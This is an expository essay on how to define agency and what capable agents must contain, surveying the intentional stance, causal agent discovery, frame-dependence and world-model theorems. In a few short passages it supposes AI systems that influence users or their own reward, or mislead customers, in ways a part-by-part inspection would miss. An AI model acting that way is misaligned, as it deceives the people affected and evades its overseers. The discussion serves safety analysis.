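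Many philosophers once thought that knowledge is justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In one of them, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the person who gets the job has ten coins in their pocket. Smith then gets the job himself and, without realising it, also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but most people would say he was right by luck and didn't know it.

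Philosophers have spent six decades repairing the definition of knowledge and finding new counterexamples, and they still haven't agreed on one. One obvious repair is to require that the reasoning contain no false step. The counterexample is a driver who points at the only real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts and calls it a barn. The driver is right and has made no false step, yet many people feel that the driver doesn't know it is a barn.

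Computer scientists, meanwhile, made good use of a cruder definition of knowledge. Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962 that someone knows whatever is true in every situation they cannot rule out. This does not describe people accurately, since it implies that everyone knows all the logical consequences of what they know. But Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses used the same definition in the 1980s to prove limits on what computers can coordinate over an unreliable network.

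### How to judge a definition

These cases suggest how to test definitions of agency, abstraction and counterfactuals. A good definition should fit the clear cases. Turing's definition of computability covers calculating π and doing long division, while the old definition of knowledge wrongly includes Smith's belief, which was true only by accident. Carnap was right that the fit need not be exact, but where a definition departs from ordinary use, people should be able to see why the change is an improvement.

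Independent definitions of a concept should agree, because agreement makes it less likely that a definition reflects one researcher's taste. Agreement is weaker evidence when the definitions all share an assumption, so Gödel was sensible to want more than agreement.

A definition should also support theorems that aren't obvious from the definition itself. Impossibility theorems are especially good evidence of this, because ruling out every possible method or scoring tool requires saying exactly what counts as one. Engineers should also be able to design and build something that meets the definition, and check that it does.

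A definition can pass some of these tests and fail others. The definitions of fairness conflict with one another but still led to a theorem and practical advice. Hintikka's account of knowledge describes people's knowledge poorly but is useful for networks. For AI safety, I expect fit and use in design to matter most, because developers need to know whether a theorem about agents applies to their machine.

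### Is agency like computation?

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, argues that the study of agents, like early work on computation, can do without experiments. A computation is the same whether silicon or a person with a pencil carries it out, and Altair expects agency to be similarly independent of its material. Scientists usually observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. With AI, Altair argues, researchers already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to know what follows from them. They therefore need to understand the information they have rather than gather more. Chemistry is different, because thought alone could not have revealed what matter is made of.

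Altair concedes some experience is necessary. Archimedes probably could not have discovered the theory of computation, because nothing in his life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine. People in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, could have discovered it without knowing about transistors. Altair thinks today's researchers have enough experience of agents to be in Babbage's position. The most powerful agents do not exist yet, and building one to experiment on would be far too dangerous.

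The essay originally presented Turing as someone trying to build better computers. Commenters pointed out that he was trying to solve Hilbert's problem and that his practical work came later, and Altair welcomed the correction. I think the correction weakens the comparison with agent foundations. Hilbert's problem gave Turing a way to tell when his definition was good enough, and researchers in agent foundations have no agreed problem that does this for them. Turing also had many clear cases of computation to work from, since in 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations.

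One commenter disagreed with nearly everything in the essay, arguing that most mathematics, however elegant, never finds a practical use, and that people remember only the parts that did. Computation might be a rare concept that formalises well. The commenter drew on the AI safety researcher Connor Leahy, who had contrasted computation, where very different definitions proved equivalent, with words such as "consciousness" that may not refer to anything coherent. The commenter also pointed out that people and current AI models can both be studied, and that both behave like agents in some ways but not others. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about a future machine.

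Altair replied that "experiments" had meant things like training neural networks, not all contact with reality. Altair constantly worries about whether the assumptions match the world and intends to test the theory once there is one, but after more than three years there was nothing yet to test. Altair and the critic both want a theory that makes predictions about real systems, but they differ over how long someone can sensibly work before checking. I mostly side with the critic, because Turing and Lipton both had ways to prove a proposal wrong without a laboratory. Turing could check his definition against known calculations straight away, and Lipton could find a leak in the poker scheme by examining it.

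Another commenter defended conceptual work by citing Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Galileo's idea of velocity at an instant, and information theory. Most experiments are forgotten too, and a few great successes can justify many failures. The critic answered that scientists accepted theories like Einstein's only after extensive testing. This seems right about physics, but it doesn't show that the thinking was unnecessary, because without it there would have been nothing to test.

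A third possibility is that agents are more like the subjects of complex-systems research, where people can prove some neat results but have to observe or simulate the rest. One commenter gave the example of Kleiber's law, under which an animal's energy use rises roughly as the three-quarter power of its mass. Biologists first found the pattern in measurements, and decades later Geoffrey West and colleagues derived it from the geometry of the networks that carry supplies around a body. If agency is like this, mathematics will still be valuable, but theorists will need measurements to find out what to explain.

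In September 2018, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the broader disagreement a name, "realism about rationality". According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, Ngo meant the view that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness in biology. Physicists can write momentum as mass times velocity and prove things about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but it has no short formula because it depends on nearly everything about an organism and its surroundings. Ngo was sceptical of the realist view at the time. He accepted that astronomers had been right to look for simple laws of planetary motion, but thought that experiments are better than elegant equations for finding out what makes someone happy or a company succeed.

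The people involved do not agree on what the dispute is about. Someone could think that there is no perfect theory of rationality and still expect partial definitions to help. Ngo has since written, in a comment under Altair's essay, that he now holds something very close to the view he had criticised, and that he thinks people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. One person's change of mind is not strong evidence, but it suggests that intuition about which concepts are like momentum is not very reliable.

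### A bet on cryptography

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is the most prominent attempt to repeat cryptography's success, this time in AI safety. Shafi Goldwasser founded it in 2026 with Vinod Vaikuntanathan, another leading cryptographer, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to do so. RESI describes itself as a bet that researchers can turn vague ideas about safety into exact definitions and then invent mechanisms that satisfy them. Like MIRI's researchers, RESI's founders argue that good test results are not enough. Early ciphers were repeatedly broken and patched, and the founders think AI safety is now at a similar stage.

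RESI's plans differ from Altair's in ways that answer some of the criticism. It intends to develop definitions and mechanisms together and test promising ones in real systems, using AI tools at every stage. It also wants to learn what is impossible under explicit assumptions, and whether guarantees still hold when people combine several safe parts into a larger system. Possible subjects include ways to check work that people delegate to an AI, and incentives that still work when a machine acts strategically. The institute has not yet settled its working groups, so it has no results.

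The comparison with cryptography has weaknesses. A cryptographer designs a cipher to meet a definition, while developers train an AI model and find out afterwards what it does. The attacker in the encryption game wins by correctly guessing a coin toss, but nobody has an equally clear rule for when an AI has caused harm. Cryptographers also rest their proofs on a few well-studied number problems, and it is unclear what would serve that purpose for a trained network.

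Cryptographers, however, allowed the attacker to be any efficient program and specified only what it receives and what it must fail to do, so they never had to define a spy. If RESI can do the same for an AI that might work against its operators, some useful guarantees may not require a definition of agency.

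## What makes a physical system an agent?

A definition of agency should include people and chess programs and exclude rocks. The definition suggested by the standard picture of rational choice, that an agent is a system whose behaviour maximises some utility function, is too broad because every system meets it, including rocks.

### Why a utility function is not enough

Take any system, write down everything it does, and call that history $h^*$. Then define a utility function as follows:

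$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Whatever a system does, it maximises a utility function $u$ that ranks that exact behaviour highest. A rock that rolls down a hill maximises the utility of rolling down that hill in exactly that way. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* to show that a system can maximise utility without having goals in any ordinary sense. Assigning zero utility to every history also works, because all behaviour is then equally good. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) traces that version to work by Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng around 2000 on inferring a system's goals from its behaviour.

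Coherence arguments seem to offer more. They show that others can exploit anyone whose preferences are inconsistent. A collector might pay a dollar to swap a red stamp for a blue one, a dollar to swap blue for green, and a dollar to swap green for red. A dealer can take three dollars, leave the collector with the original red stamp, and start again. Some people have inferred that because advanced AI would avoid such losses, it must pursue goals consistently.

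The inference has a gap, because the collector may enjoy swapping stamps. Katja Grace (2021) makes this point in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* with the example of a traveller who pays to go to Paris and pays again to return home, but has not been cheated. An observer can call a loop of trades a loss only if they already know that the agent cares about where it ends up and not about the trades themselves. Coherence arguments therefore describe how a goal-directed agent should choose, but they cannot show that a given system has goals.

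Coherence arguments become more informative when there is some other reason to think a system cares about outcomes. Developers often reward AI systems for results, such as a correct answer or a won game, which discourages behaviour that repeats without achieving anything. Grace argues that there is then pressure towards coherence, because an agent that cares about outcomes even a little has a reason to remove inconsistencies that keep it from achieving them. This plausibly explains how a partly goal-directed system might change, but it provides no test for whether a system has goals.

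One possible test of agency is whether mentioning a goal shortens the description of a system. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply to Shah, considers a robot that just twitches. A utility function that ranks those twitches highest has to list them all, so it is no shorter than a list of the robot's movements. But for a chess program, "it tries to win" replaces an enormous table of positions and moves.

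### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar proposal decades earlier. He distinguished several ways to predict what a system will do. Someone taking the physical stance towards a chess computer predicts its moves from the laws of physics and the state of its circuits, while someone taking the design stance predicts them from what its parts are for. Someone taking the intentional stance assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then works out what a sensible player would do. For Dennett, a system is an agent if the intentional stance is a good way to predict it. A rock rolling downhill doesn't qualify, because assuming that it wants to reach the valley doesn't improve on a prediction based on gravity.

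On this view, whether a system is an agent depends partly on who is predicting it. A being that could calculate the path of every electron in the chess computer would gain nothing by describing it as trying to win. Several researchers have therefore tried to define agency by a condition on the system itself instead of by what is useful to a predictor.

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, started with beliefs. They model a system as a machine that has an internal state and moves to a new one, perhaps at random, each time it receives an input. An interpretation map assigns a belief to each state, in the form of probabilities for various hypotheses about the outside world. The map is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires whenever the state changes. In the simplest case, where the hidden fact stays the same, the condition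 is:

$$\psi(h \mid y') = \frac{\psi(h \mid y)\,\phi(s \mid h)}{\sum_k \psi(k \mid y)\,\phi(s \mid k)}$$

Here $y$ is the state before the input $s$, and $y'$ is any state that can follow it. The map assigns probability $\psi(h \mid y)$ to hypothesis $h$ when the machine is in state $y$, and $\phi(s \mid h)$ is the probability of the input if $h$ is true.

One example is a machine that receives a series of heads and tails and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. We can interpret it as working out which of two coins somebody is tossing. Suppose one coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, the other one-third, and both are equally likely at the start. Each head then doubles the odds in favour of the first coin and each tail halves them, so a stored value of 2 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent belief that it is the first coin. The interpretation is consistent because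 the stored number always matches the correct odds.

But suppose one coin lands heads three-quarters of the time and the other one-quarter. Each head now triples the odds, and a stored value of 2 means a belief of 90 per cent. This interpretation is also consistent, and nothing inside the machine gives a reason to prefer either one. The machine might even be counting people in and out through a turnstile, with no coins involved. Virgo and colleagues accept this because a reasoner can be consistent but wrong.

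The condition excludes some systems. If a machine is so noisy that any input can send it from any state to any other, the same state has to represent both the belief after a head and the belief after a tail. The belief can then never change, so the machine has only a trivial interpretation, as does a rock that we model as having a single state.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, added goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard decision problem in which someone acts to collect rewards in a world they can only partly see. They define an agent as a system paired with a POMDP, such that the system's states encode correctly updated beliefs about the hidden part of the problem and its outputs are the best actions given those beliefs. The definition is exact, and in principle anyone who knows how the system works can check it.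 However, adding goals brings back the original difficulty. If the reward is always zero, every action is a best action, so how demanding the definition is depends on which rewards are allowed. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects interpretation maps to a result in control theory about when a controller must contain a model of its surroundings.

Most observers can see only what a system does, so McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) ignore internal states in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They assume that an observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer then looks for an imaginary environment, with a success signal that the system may not be able to see, in which this behaviour gives the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. Any such environment is a permissible account of what the system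 believes and wants.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that there is always an environment in which a system's behaviour is optimal. If the behaviour involves no chance, there is even an environment in which it is the *only* optimal behaviour. In that environment, any departure from what the system actually does makes success permanently impossible. A rolling rock can then be described as believing that it must roll exactly as it does to have any hope of success. McGregor and colleagues call this result, in a sense, a no-go theorem. It threatens any attempt to identify agents by whether their behaviour is optimal for something, even if the observer knows what the system would do in every situation.

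They also found that beliefs and goals are hard to separate. Suppose a system's first step succeeds 90 per cent of the time and leads to room X, where only action A brings another success. Otherwise it fails and leads to room Y, where only action B brings success. The system cannot tell the rooms apart. It needs only one success, so it should always choose B, which guarantees at least one, whereas A leaves the chance at 90 per cent. An outside observer would say that the system is probably in X, but it acts as if it were certain to be in Y, because its choice matters only there. The belief that explains its behaviour therefore differs from the one the evidence supports.

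McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out an important part of Dennett's idea: the intentional stance is far more useful for some systems than for others. They have no way to rank one interpretation above another, and suspect that doing so requires considering limits on memory and computation. Such limits do change which behaviour is best. A driver who has to turn off at the second of two identical junctions, but cannot remember whether they have passed the first, will fail if they always turn or never turn. Turning at random half the time succeeds on a quarter of trips, which is the best a driver without that memory can do. But nobody has yet used this observation to develop a test that distinguishes a chess program from a rock.

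### The causal definition

A rock of just the right size can be optimal for blocking a pipe, but only by accident, because a wider pipe would not make the rock any bigger. By contrast, a firm that sets the best price for its product would probably change the price if it found out that customers had become more sensitive to it.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds a definition on this contrast. It proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions had different effects. The definition uses Pearl's causal models but gives each ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. An experimenter can therefore change the rules of a situation as well as the events in it.

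Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (variable $D$), but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time. Its final position is $X$. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left, and $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. Arrows run from $D$ to $X$ and from $X$ to $U$. The mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule, how slippery the ice is and where the cheese usually is.

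Going right gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. The experimenter now changes one mechanism at a time, and runs enough trials for the mouse to learn about each change:

| Situation | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 70 per cent | 30 per cent | Right |
| Ice makes it slip 75 per cent of the time | 30 per cent | 70 per cent | Left |
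| Cheese is on the left 90 per cent of the time | 30 per cent | 70 per cent | Left |

The mouse's decision rule responds to the ice and to the cheese, so the algorithm draws an arrow to the rule from each of those mechanisms. It then has to separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what is only a means. The experimenter breaks the link between position and cheese, so that the mouse has the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up. The mouse then stops caring how slippery the ice is, which shows that position was only a means. The cheese affects nothing else in the model, so there is no link from it to break, and the response to the cheese remains.

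The last check tests whether the mouse responds because of what its choice brings about. The experimenter removes the choice's effect on where the mouse goes. An ideal mouse then has no reason to change its decision rule with the location of the cheese, so the response disappears. If the rule still changed, some direct physical influence would have to be changing it. The algorithm classifies $D$ as a decision, $U$ as the goal and $X$ as neither.

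Kenton and colleagues proved that the algorithm always recovers the right diagram under five assumptions. One is that every agent chooses optimally in every situation the experimenter creates, and another is that the experimenter can set the mechanisms freely. The theorem therefore shows that if a system already consists of perfectly rational agents, the algorithm will find them. We can conclude much less from it about a real mouse, which may be slow to learn or not hungry.

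Even so, the definition avoids the triviality problem, because it depends on how a system responds to particular changes in a particular world. Kenton and colleagues also used it to find a mistake in a safety argument. Earlier researchers had proposed a content-recommendation system that would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. But if developers train that model on past clicks, people's reactions to recommendations shape the model, and the model shapes the system's policy. The system may then be influencing people in a goal-directed way, which the earlier researchers' diagram could not show.

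The definition has some odd consequences. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will carry on as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process of training a game-playing program as an agent but, in general, not the finished program once it is frozen. Present-day language models complicate this, because a chatbot whose weights no longer change can still read that a button now does the opposite of what it used to do, and press a different one.

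### Definitions based on information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, doubt that behaviour can settle the matter at all, because systems that behave alike can work very differently inside. They look at how a system transforms its inputs and sort systems into three classes:

- A Class I system has no memory. It passes its input on, perhaps stronger or weaker and with some noise.
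- A Class II system has a memory, so its response depends on past inputs, but the rule that produces the response is fixed.
- A Class III system also changes its rule in the light of its own past outputs.

In symbols, a Class III system satisfies:

$$R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t)$$

$I_t$ is the input at time $t$, $R_t$ is the response, $\varepsilon_t$ is noise, and $\mathcal{T}_t$ is the current rule, which $\mathcal{G}$ updates after every response. Kagan and colleagues propose that being in Class III is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be an agent.

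They illustrated the classes by simulating three devices under a regularly alternating signal. A simple thermostat switch responded at once, and its response didn't depend on earlier signals. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it, responded with a lag but settled into the same loop on every cycle. A memristor that also adjusted its own sensitivity traced a loop that gradually shifted. Engineers could look for these measurable differences in computer chips or in cultures of living brain cells.

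The boundaries between the classes are not as firm as they look in the equations. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I but "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" to mean on/off control. In their simulation, an external clock operates the thermostat's switch, so the device isn't controlling a temperature. More generally, an observer can treat the changing rule $\mathcal{T}_t$ as part of the system's memory, and the larger system then has a fixed rule, $\mathcal{G}$, for updating everything. Whether a system belongs to Class II or Class III thus depends on what the observer counts as memory and what as rule. A language model with fixed weights could be in either class, depending on whether the text it has read so far counts as memory or as part of the rule.

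Independent definitions of computation turned out to agree exactly, but these definitions of agency disagree even about whether a thermostat is an agent. The behavioural theory of McGregor and colleagues allows us to treat it as one, Kenton and colleagues count it as one only if we include its designers, and Kagan and colleagues say it is not one.

### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel and colleagues offer an explanation for such disagreements. They start from an account in which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer cannot check any of these conditions without first making a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. The table works through a thermostat under two possible frames:

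| | Narrow frame | Broad frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The device on the wall | The device and the people who design it |
| Source of action | The variables are room temperature and switch position, and the first determines the second | The variables also include the heater's effect and the thermostat's design, which responds to that effect |
| Goal | A goal counts only if it predicts more than the wiring diagram does, and this one does not | A goal counts if it helps explain the system, and "keep the room at 20 degrees" explains the wiring |
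| Adaptation | Only a change in the device's own rule counts, and the rule never changes | A redesign counts, and the designers would make one if heaters changed |
| Verdict | Not an agent | An agent |

Abel and colleagues illustrate the problem of drawing an agent's boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. AI programs raise the same problem, since one can include all the layers of a neural network in the agent or only the last few. That choice can change the agent's best policy.

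Abel and colleagues discuss only one formal test for the source of an action, which Kenton and colleagues proposed in *Discovering Agents*. As Kenton and colleagues had pointed out, the test's answer depends on the choice of variables, even though the source seems clear in cases such as a bird flapping its wings or a wrecking ball knocking over a wall.

Whether a system has a goal depends on which goals count as meaningful. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees". Similarly, the engineer Lotfi Zadeh observed in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A working thermostat changes its output as the room cools, but it follows one unchanging rule.

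Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical. They leave a mathematical definition of a frame, and a proof that agency depends on one, to future work. Their examples show that people can reasonably make these choices in different ways, but not that every choice is equally good, although the paper repeatedly calls the choices arbitrary.

Kagan and colleagues reject this idea because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. This worry seems to go too far, because a property can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. For example, a passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform. Once we specify the frame, anyone who measures her speed will get the same answer. Similarly, under the causal definition, the experiments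 have definite results once we specify the variables.

Physics also has rules for converting a measurement from one frame to another, and quantities on which all frames agree. Theories of agency have very little of either. Kenton and colleagues provide a small part of a conversion rule. If a model leaves out an agent's real goal, their algorithm will label the direct causes of that goal as goals instead. An experimenter who left out the cheese would conclude that the mouse wanted to be on the right-hand square. This error is predictable, and adding the missing variable corrects it.

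The comparison with physics fits some of the four choices better than others. A boundary and a set of variables are like a frame of reference, because they specify what we are measuring. A standard for what counts as a goal or as adaptation is more like a definition of speed. Two people who use different standards are asking different questions, and it would be clearer to give the answers different names, as Carnap did with the two meanings of "confirms". Frame-dependence therefore doesn't rule out a definition of agency, but the definition needs to take the boundary and the variables as parameters, and should fix the remaining standards itself.

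### AI models and firms made of AIs

"Is this AI model an agent?" is therefore an incomplete question. A file of weights on a disk does nothing, but the same weights may adapt to many kinds of change when they run in a program that lets the model use tools and see the results. The company that retrains the model each month can adapt to more. A safety assessor needs to specify which of these systems they mean and which changes they are testing for. Whether anyone can measure the answer in real models is a separate question that requires experiments.

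When a firm consists of many AIs, it can be unclear how many agents there are. Suppose separate AIs handle the firm's prices, advertising and purchasing. To test the firm as a whole, we could change how customers respond to prices, let the firm find out, and see whether it changes its prices. We could then make prices have no effect on sales and see whether the firm stops adjusting them in this way. If it does, the firm is an agent with respect to its prices, even if none of the AIs inside it represents the firm's overall goal.

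The number of agents inside the firm depends on the level of detail in the model. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common design for learning systems in which one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, uses these predictions to choose actions. With all the variables included, their algorithm finds two agents with different goals. A coarser model of the same system contains one agent that pursues reward. Both descriptions are accurate. When a person and a robot assistant have exactly the same goal, the algorithm merges them into a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error that they hope to fix. It would also merge a firm's AIs if they all maximised the firm's profit. That might satisfy a regulator who wanted to hold the firm responsible, but not an engineer looking for the one faulty AI.

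Choosing the wrong level can hide a danger. The actor and critic together try to influence their reward, but in one plausible diagram of the system, only the critic appears as an agent. Because the critic only tries to make accurate predictions, a standard analysis of this diagram would conclude that the system is not trying to influence its reward. Similarly, each of a firm's AIs could pass an inspection for an aim such as misleading customers, while the firm as a whole adjusted its behaviour to whatever misled them best. An inspector would have to run the experiments on the whole firm to detect this.

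## What must any capable agent contain?

Selection theorems show what a system must contain if it succeeds at certain tasks. They mostly set aside two questions that a definition of agency has to settle, namely where an agent ends and what counts as a goal. John Wentworth introduced the name in 2021. The idea is that evolution, markets and training all select systems for success, so they also select for whatever success requires. Much of this work concerns world models, meaning information inside an agent that could be used to predict the effects of its actions.

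### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). Their regulator observes the state $S$ of a system and makes a response $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. A thermostat, for example, might respond to the weather outside, and the weather and the heating together determine the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

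$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\,\log_2 p(z)$$

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcome becomes more varied.

The proof can be illustrated with a heating regulator that, in the same frosty weather, sometimes chooses a high setting and sometimes a low one. If the two settings lead to different room temperatures, the outcomes would vary less if the regulator always chose the setting that leads to the more common temperature, so it isn't the best possible regulator. If both settings lead to the same temperature, choosing between them at random is harmless but, in Conant and Ashby's words, "unnecessarily complex". The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds to the same state in the same way, so its response is a function of the state. Conant and Ashby called this function a model.

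However, the function can be constant. A photographer who wants a room to be equally dark whatever the weather can keep the shutters closed. Closed shutters are a perfect regulator because the outcome never varies, but they carry no information about the weather. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* concludes that the theorem is a neat result about entropy but reveals little about models. Conant and Ashby themselves remarked that one could apparently make almost any claim of this kind and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions", although they thought their own definition was natural enough to be worth stating.

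*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) offers a repair based on Virgo's earlier maps from internal states to beliefs. It proves that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. But the beliefs may be trivial, as they would be for the shutters, and the observer supplies both the interpretation and the standard of success. To reach a stronger conclusion, a theorem has to assume a more demanding kind of success than keeping one thing steady.

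### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can handle a wide enough range of long tasks must contain an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without any internal representation.

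*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" for several different things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues define it precisely as a set of estimated transition probabilities with a known limit on the error. Each transition probability, $P_{ss'}(a)$, is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

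The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, where every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state and never acts at random. It is given goals made of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", and a goal may offer alternatives joined by "or". A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest alternative. The agent must be competent at every goal up to depth $n$, meaning its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

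The proof works by offering the agent a series of choices. Imagine a robot and a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. We give the robot this goal: either press the left button now and then have the door open *at most* $k$ times in ten pushes, or press the right button now and have it open *more than* $k$ times. We ask again with different values of $k$:

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Better button |
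|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 per cent | 85 per cent | Right |
| 6 | 35 per cent | 65 per cent | Right |
| 7 | 62 per cent | 38 per cent | Left |
| 8 | 85 per cent | 15 per cent | Left |

A robot that chooses well switches buttons at $k = 7$, which reveals that the door opens on about 70 per cent of pushes. We only need to see which button it presses for each goal, and never have to watch the door. Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers the whole model. An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. The error satisfies:

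$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the estimate and $P$ the true probability. Suppose we ask about 100 pushes instead of ten. Each push takes two steps and the button takes one, so $n$ is 201. With a failure rate of 10 per cent, the estimate for the door is within 5 percentage points of the truth. If the robot achieves only half the best possible success rate, the limit on the error is about 6.5 points. For any failure rate below 100 per cent, we can make this limit as small as we like by using longer goals.

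The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If one push in a thousand jams the door shut until a locksmith frees it, the same calculation allows an error more than three times the probability of a jam. The robot could treat jamming as impossible and still meet the standard. This is a serious limitation for safety, where rare accidents often matter most.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then asked them to choose between goals of various lengths. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 with the least experience and the shortest goals to 0.031 with the most experience and long goals. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents, but the procedure still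 worked well on average.

However, Richens and colleagues built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The procedure had access only to the agents' choices, so the experiment is good evidence that the procedure can extract a model when an agent has one. It isn't evidence that an agent built without a model will develop one, so that claim depends on the proof.

### Average regret and hidden information

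An agent that is excellent at a thousand goals and hopeless at one violates the theorem's main assumption. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces it with a condition on the agent's average performance. The measure is regret, the shortfall from the best possible result:

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{V}{V^*}$$

$V$ is the agent's chance of success at a task, and $V^*$ is the best achievable chance. Richens and colleagues limit the regret on the agent's worst goal, while Nayebi limits the average regret over a specified set of tasks and lets the agent choose at random.

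Nayebi turns each prediction into a bet on whether some result will follow a sequence of actions. Let $m$ be the distance between the result's probability and one half, and let $w$ be the probability that the agent picks the worse side of the bet. Then:

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

Suppose a result has an 80 per cent chance and the agent bets on it nine times in ten. The agent wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of the time, but would win 80 per cent if it always bet on that result. Its regret is the shortfall as a share of the best possible rate, 6/80 = 7.5 per cent. The formula gives the same answer with $m = 0.3$ and $w = 0.1$. An agent with low average regret must therefore usually pick the better side, except on bets that are close to even, where picking the worse side barely lowers its chance of winning.

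Weakening the assumption also weakens the result. In Nayebi's version of the theorem for fully visible environments, the limit on the average error includes a term proportional to the average regret that longer goals don't remove. This makes sense because an agent with low average regret could still be completely wrong about a small part of its world.

Bets can also deal with environments that the agent only partly sees, which Richens and colleagues had left open. For example, a robot might watch someone put a parcel behind one of two identical doors, then later have to bet on whether it is behind the left one. Because people occasionally move parcels, the chance is 90 per cent if the parcel went left and 10 per cent if it went right. The closed doors look the same either way. A robot whose memory doesn't distinguish the two cases must bet the same way in both, so it wins half its bets on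 average when it could have won 90 per cent, a regret of 44 per cent. Any robot with a lower regret on this pair of cases must have kept some trace of where the parcel went.

These bets show which result the agent considers more likely but not by how much, because it makes the same bet whether the chance is 60 or 90 per cent. Nayebi recovers these probabilities by letting the agent choose between the uncertain result and lotteries with known odds, and finding the odds at which it switches. The recovered probabilities are predictions about things the agent can observe. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so even perfect predictions of those observations could not distinguish between the mechanisms.

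Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, reached the stronger-sounding conclusion that an agent's choices reveal the probabilities of the hidden states themselves. But the goals in this proof refer directly to the hidden states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so. After the first choice, the agent's best plan is to move at random until the required events have happened. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd, and that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe.

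### When nothing is forced

All these conclusions depend on the tasks. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it can do its job without predicting anything, as Nayebi explains in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (2026). Richens and colleagues proved more generally that an agent that is perfect at single-step goals needs to know only which action is best, and that its choices may be consistent with any values of the underlying probabilities. For example, if every action in some state has the same effect, any choice is optimal whether that effect is certain or almost impossible.

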